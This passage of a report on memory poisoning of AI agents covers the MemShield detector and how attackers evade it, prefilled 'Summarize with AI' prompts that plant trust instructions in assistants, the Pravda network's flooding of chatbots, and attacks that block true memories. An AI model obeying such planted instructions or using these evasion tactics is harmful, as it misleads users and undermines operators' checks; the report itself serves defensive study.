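A monitor can also look for signs that several notes are the work of one party. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, presented a detector of this kind at a workshop of ICML, a machine-learning conference. Whenever the agent retrieves a batch of notes, MemShield ignores their content at first and calculates three numbers from their metadata:

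- Timing: the share of pairs of notes written within a set interval of each other.
- Writers: 1 − (number of different writers / number of notes).
- Context: the largest share of the notes that have the same context tag, such as a session name.

MemShield combines these into a score and flags the batch if it scores higher than about 95% of clean batches would. Otherwise, a language model judges each note in turn, and MemShield flags the batch if any note looks malicious enough.

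In Deshmukh and colleagues' example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, and the agent retrieves four notes. One is a genuine definition. The other three state that a vegan could, and they share a writer and a session and have timestamps two seconds apart. Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so the timing score is 0.5. The four notes have two writers, so the writer score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Three of the four notes share a session, so the session score is 0.75. The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the batch.

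Deshmukh and colleagues tested 48 combinations of language model, search method and dataset, with 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches in each. The judge alone caught 38% of poisoned batches on average. The metadata score caught 99%, both alone and combined with the judge, so the judge added almost nothing to detection. The full system flagged 9.6% of clean batches. In the workshop abstract, Deshmukh and Das give a statistical bound of about 8.2% on false alarms, but it covers only the judge, not the metadata score that runs before it.

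These results are for attackers who made no attempt to hide their coordination. Attackers who did were harder to catch:

| Attacker's change | Poisoned batches caught |
|---|---|
| Spaces out the writing times | 87% |
| Uses a different writer for each note | 73% |
| Avoids all three signals | 47% |

An attacker needs only patience to space out the notes and a few accounts to pose as different writers. An attacker who does both and also varies the context gets more than half of the batches through.

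An attacker is also harder to detect when he plants fewer notes. MemShield caught every batch with four or more poisoned notes, 93% of those with three and 73% of those with two. A corroboration rule that requires two sources gives him no reason to plant more than two notes, the batch size MemShield catches least often. A single poisoned note is outside MemShield's scope because it involves no coordination.

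Ordinary work can also look like coordination. Suppose an agent saves four notes after one meeting and later retrieves them together. The notes share a writer and a session and were saved at nearly the same time, so they score 1 for timing, 0.75 for writers and 1 for context. All three scores are higher than in the sandwich attack, and MemShield would flag the batch. MemShield would therefore need a way to recognise and exempt an agent's own notes from a single session, but the exemption would also help an attacker who got text into that session.

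### Messages that seem to come from the user

In the third form, the attacker gets a trusted label for a single item, so no sources need to agree. Many web pages now have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that add an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

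Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses, not criminal groups. Free tools and website plugins produce the buttons, so a company needs almost no technical skill to use the method.

This is good evidence that companies attempt memory poisoning outside the laboratory, but it doesn't show how often these attempts succeed. Microsoft gives no success rate and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

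The method is a problem for origin labels because the text arrives through the same channel as the user's own words, so a label based only on that channel would mark it as the user's. If such a link planted a supplier's account number, TMA-NM would treat the number as trusted without requiring a second source. Xu and colleagues' firewall would probably do better, because it would still require confirmation before the payment. Forged origins also weakened Wu and colleagues' CURATOR.

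More precise labels would remedy this. The assistant's software can detect whether text came from a link or from the keyboard, and could give text from a link the same low trust as an outside web page. Pasted text is harder to classify because people often paste their own notes, but they can also be tricked into pasting an attacker's prompt, which Microsoft lists as another route.

Most of the prompts that Microsoft found are requests for trust rather than statements of fact. If an assistant consults its memory to decide which sources are reliable, a company can use such a prompt to add itself to the trusted list and then count as corroboration for later claims. The operator should therefore keep the list outside the memory, where only the operator can change it. Microsoft adds that a trusted site may have comment sections, and that an assistant may also trust what strangers write in them.

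### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin news sites unrelated to the newspaper Pravda, is the largest known example of one party posing as many sources. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a report for the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024, or roughly 65 per site per day.

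The sites produce no original reporting. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), they republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that an analysis by the German broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the German site's sources were Telegram channels. A rule that counts domains could therefore count 150 sources, even though tracing the material to its origins would reveal only a handful.

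Copies can also reach sources that people trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to the network in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. If an agent counts a Pravda site and a Wikipedia article that cites it as two sources, it mistakes a repeated claim for independent corroboration.

Researchers disagree about how much the network affects chatbots. Their audits asked different kinds of questions, which probably explains much of the difference in results:

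| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by the network, put to 10 chatbots | 33% of answers repeated false claims |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, put to 4 chatbots | 5% of 416 answers supported false claims |
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage, put to 2 models | 70% and 71% of answers repeated contested or false claims |

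The American Sunlight Project, a research group, introduced the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with false stories to influence language models. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, described this as the network's "potential intent". Sadeghi and Blachez went further and presented their 33% figure as confirmation that the strategy works.

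In the peer-reviewed study *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute this. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions or its scoring rules, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation along with those that repeated it. Their alternative explanation is data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds mostly unreliable pages.

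The audit by Alyukov and colleagues supports this explanation. Chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 of the 416 answers, and only four of those answers used the sites to support a false claim. All 34 came from ten narrow questions, five of which were NewsGuard's. The three questions about well-known false claims produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. But the study was small and took place on a single day in April 2025, with models that are now old. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't rule out a campaign aimed at particular gaps.

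GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, and found far higher rates. GDI, which rates the disinformation risk of websites, chose topics with a data void and looked at all Kremlin-aligned sites, so its 70% doesn't contradict the 5%. The result suggests that newer models still have the problem on thinly covered topics.

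Researchers also do not know how often ordinary users see such answers. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine per month in the European Union. The estimate comes from multiplying survey results, population sizes and search trends, so an error in any of them affects the total. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. This shows that the articles can reach models, but not how much they change the answers.

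The dispute matters less for a corroboration requirement than it first appears. Alyukov and colleagues argue that a network trying to exploit data voids would concentrate on niche topics, whereas Pravda copies nearly everything. But a network that copies everything also fills the voids, whether or not anyone planned it. Reliable sites would outnumber or contradict the copies on a well-covered topic, but a search on a niche topic may return only copies, which would all agree. A rule that counts websites would therefore do the most harm on niche topics, where an agent most needs a second source.

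These audits tested chatbots' answers, not what agents stored or did. The network shows that someone is willing to run 150 matching sites for years, but nobody has shown that the network has caused an agent to take a harmful action.

### Blocking as an attack

An attacker may want the agent to ignore a true memory rather than believe a false one. For example, a competitor might want to delay a supplier's payments, or a fraudster might want to keep a correction from taking effect. Louck's benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the attacker's action goes through, so its success rates of zero don't measure resistance to this kind of attack.

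The simplest method is to silence the sources that would confirm the memory. If n independent sources could confirm it and the rule requires k, then

sources to control in order to forge = k

sources to silence in order to block = n − k + 1

| Sources available (n) | Sources required (k) | Control to forge | Silence to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
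| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If an agent accepts a claim only when k of n independent sources confirm it, an attacker must control k sources to forge a claim or silence n − k + 1 to block a true one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one makes forgery harder by one source and blocking easier by one. Only adding independent sources can make both harder. Silencing a source is often easier than controlling it, since the attacker only has to make it unreachable when the agent queries it. Douceur's result doesn't cover silenced sources, because his model guarantees that every honest message arrives.

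Flooding can have a similar effect on people. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that swamped analysts with requests to debunk false stories. An attacker could do the same to a company by sending many forged notices of changed bank details. If each one triggers a confirmation request, genuine notices take longer to process and approval fatigue gets worse.

Attackers can also exploit defences against coordination. MemShield flags whole batches, and the flagged batch in the sandwich example contained a genuine definition. If the agent discards flagged batches, an attacker could plant several obviously coordinated notes about a supplier so that the agent also discards the genuine note whenever a search returns them together. He wouldn't need to disguise the planted notes, because the attack depends on their being flagged. Discarding only the suspicious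 notes would be safer, but MemShield's metadata score applies to the whole batch and doesn't identify which notes are suspicious.

The domain check has a similar weakness. If someone falsely records that two honest registers share a domain, TMA-NM will count them as one source, and every payment that relies on both will need approval. Records of the links between sources therefore need as much protection as the trusted list.

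Exclusion lists can also shut out true information. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites that belong to hostile state actors. For an agent, such a list would remove most of the Pravda network with little loss of information, because the sites publish nothing original. Broader filters lose more. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual language model whose developers responded to the network by removing blacklisted and sanctioned sites from their training data and filtering Russian-language text by topic. The topic filter will probably remove some accurate Russian-language reporting along with the propaganda. A large volume of falsehoods can therefore reduce what a model learns from honest sources, even if the model never repeats them.

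In the supplier case, blocking is most dangerous after a forgery has succeeded. Suppose an employee using Xu and colleagues' firewall has confirmed the fraudster's account for a year of payments. The real supplier then emails to say the account is wrong. That email has a low-trust label and no second source, so the firewall keeps the false account in place and discounts the correction. The exception suggested earlier for warnings would prevent this if it also let one credible objection suspend a confirmation until someone has checked the account.
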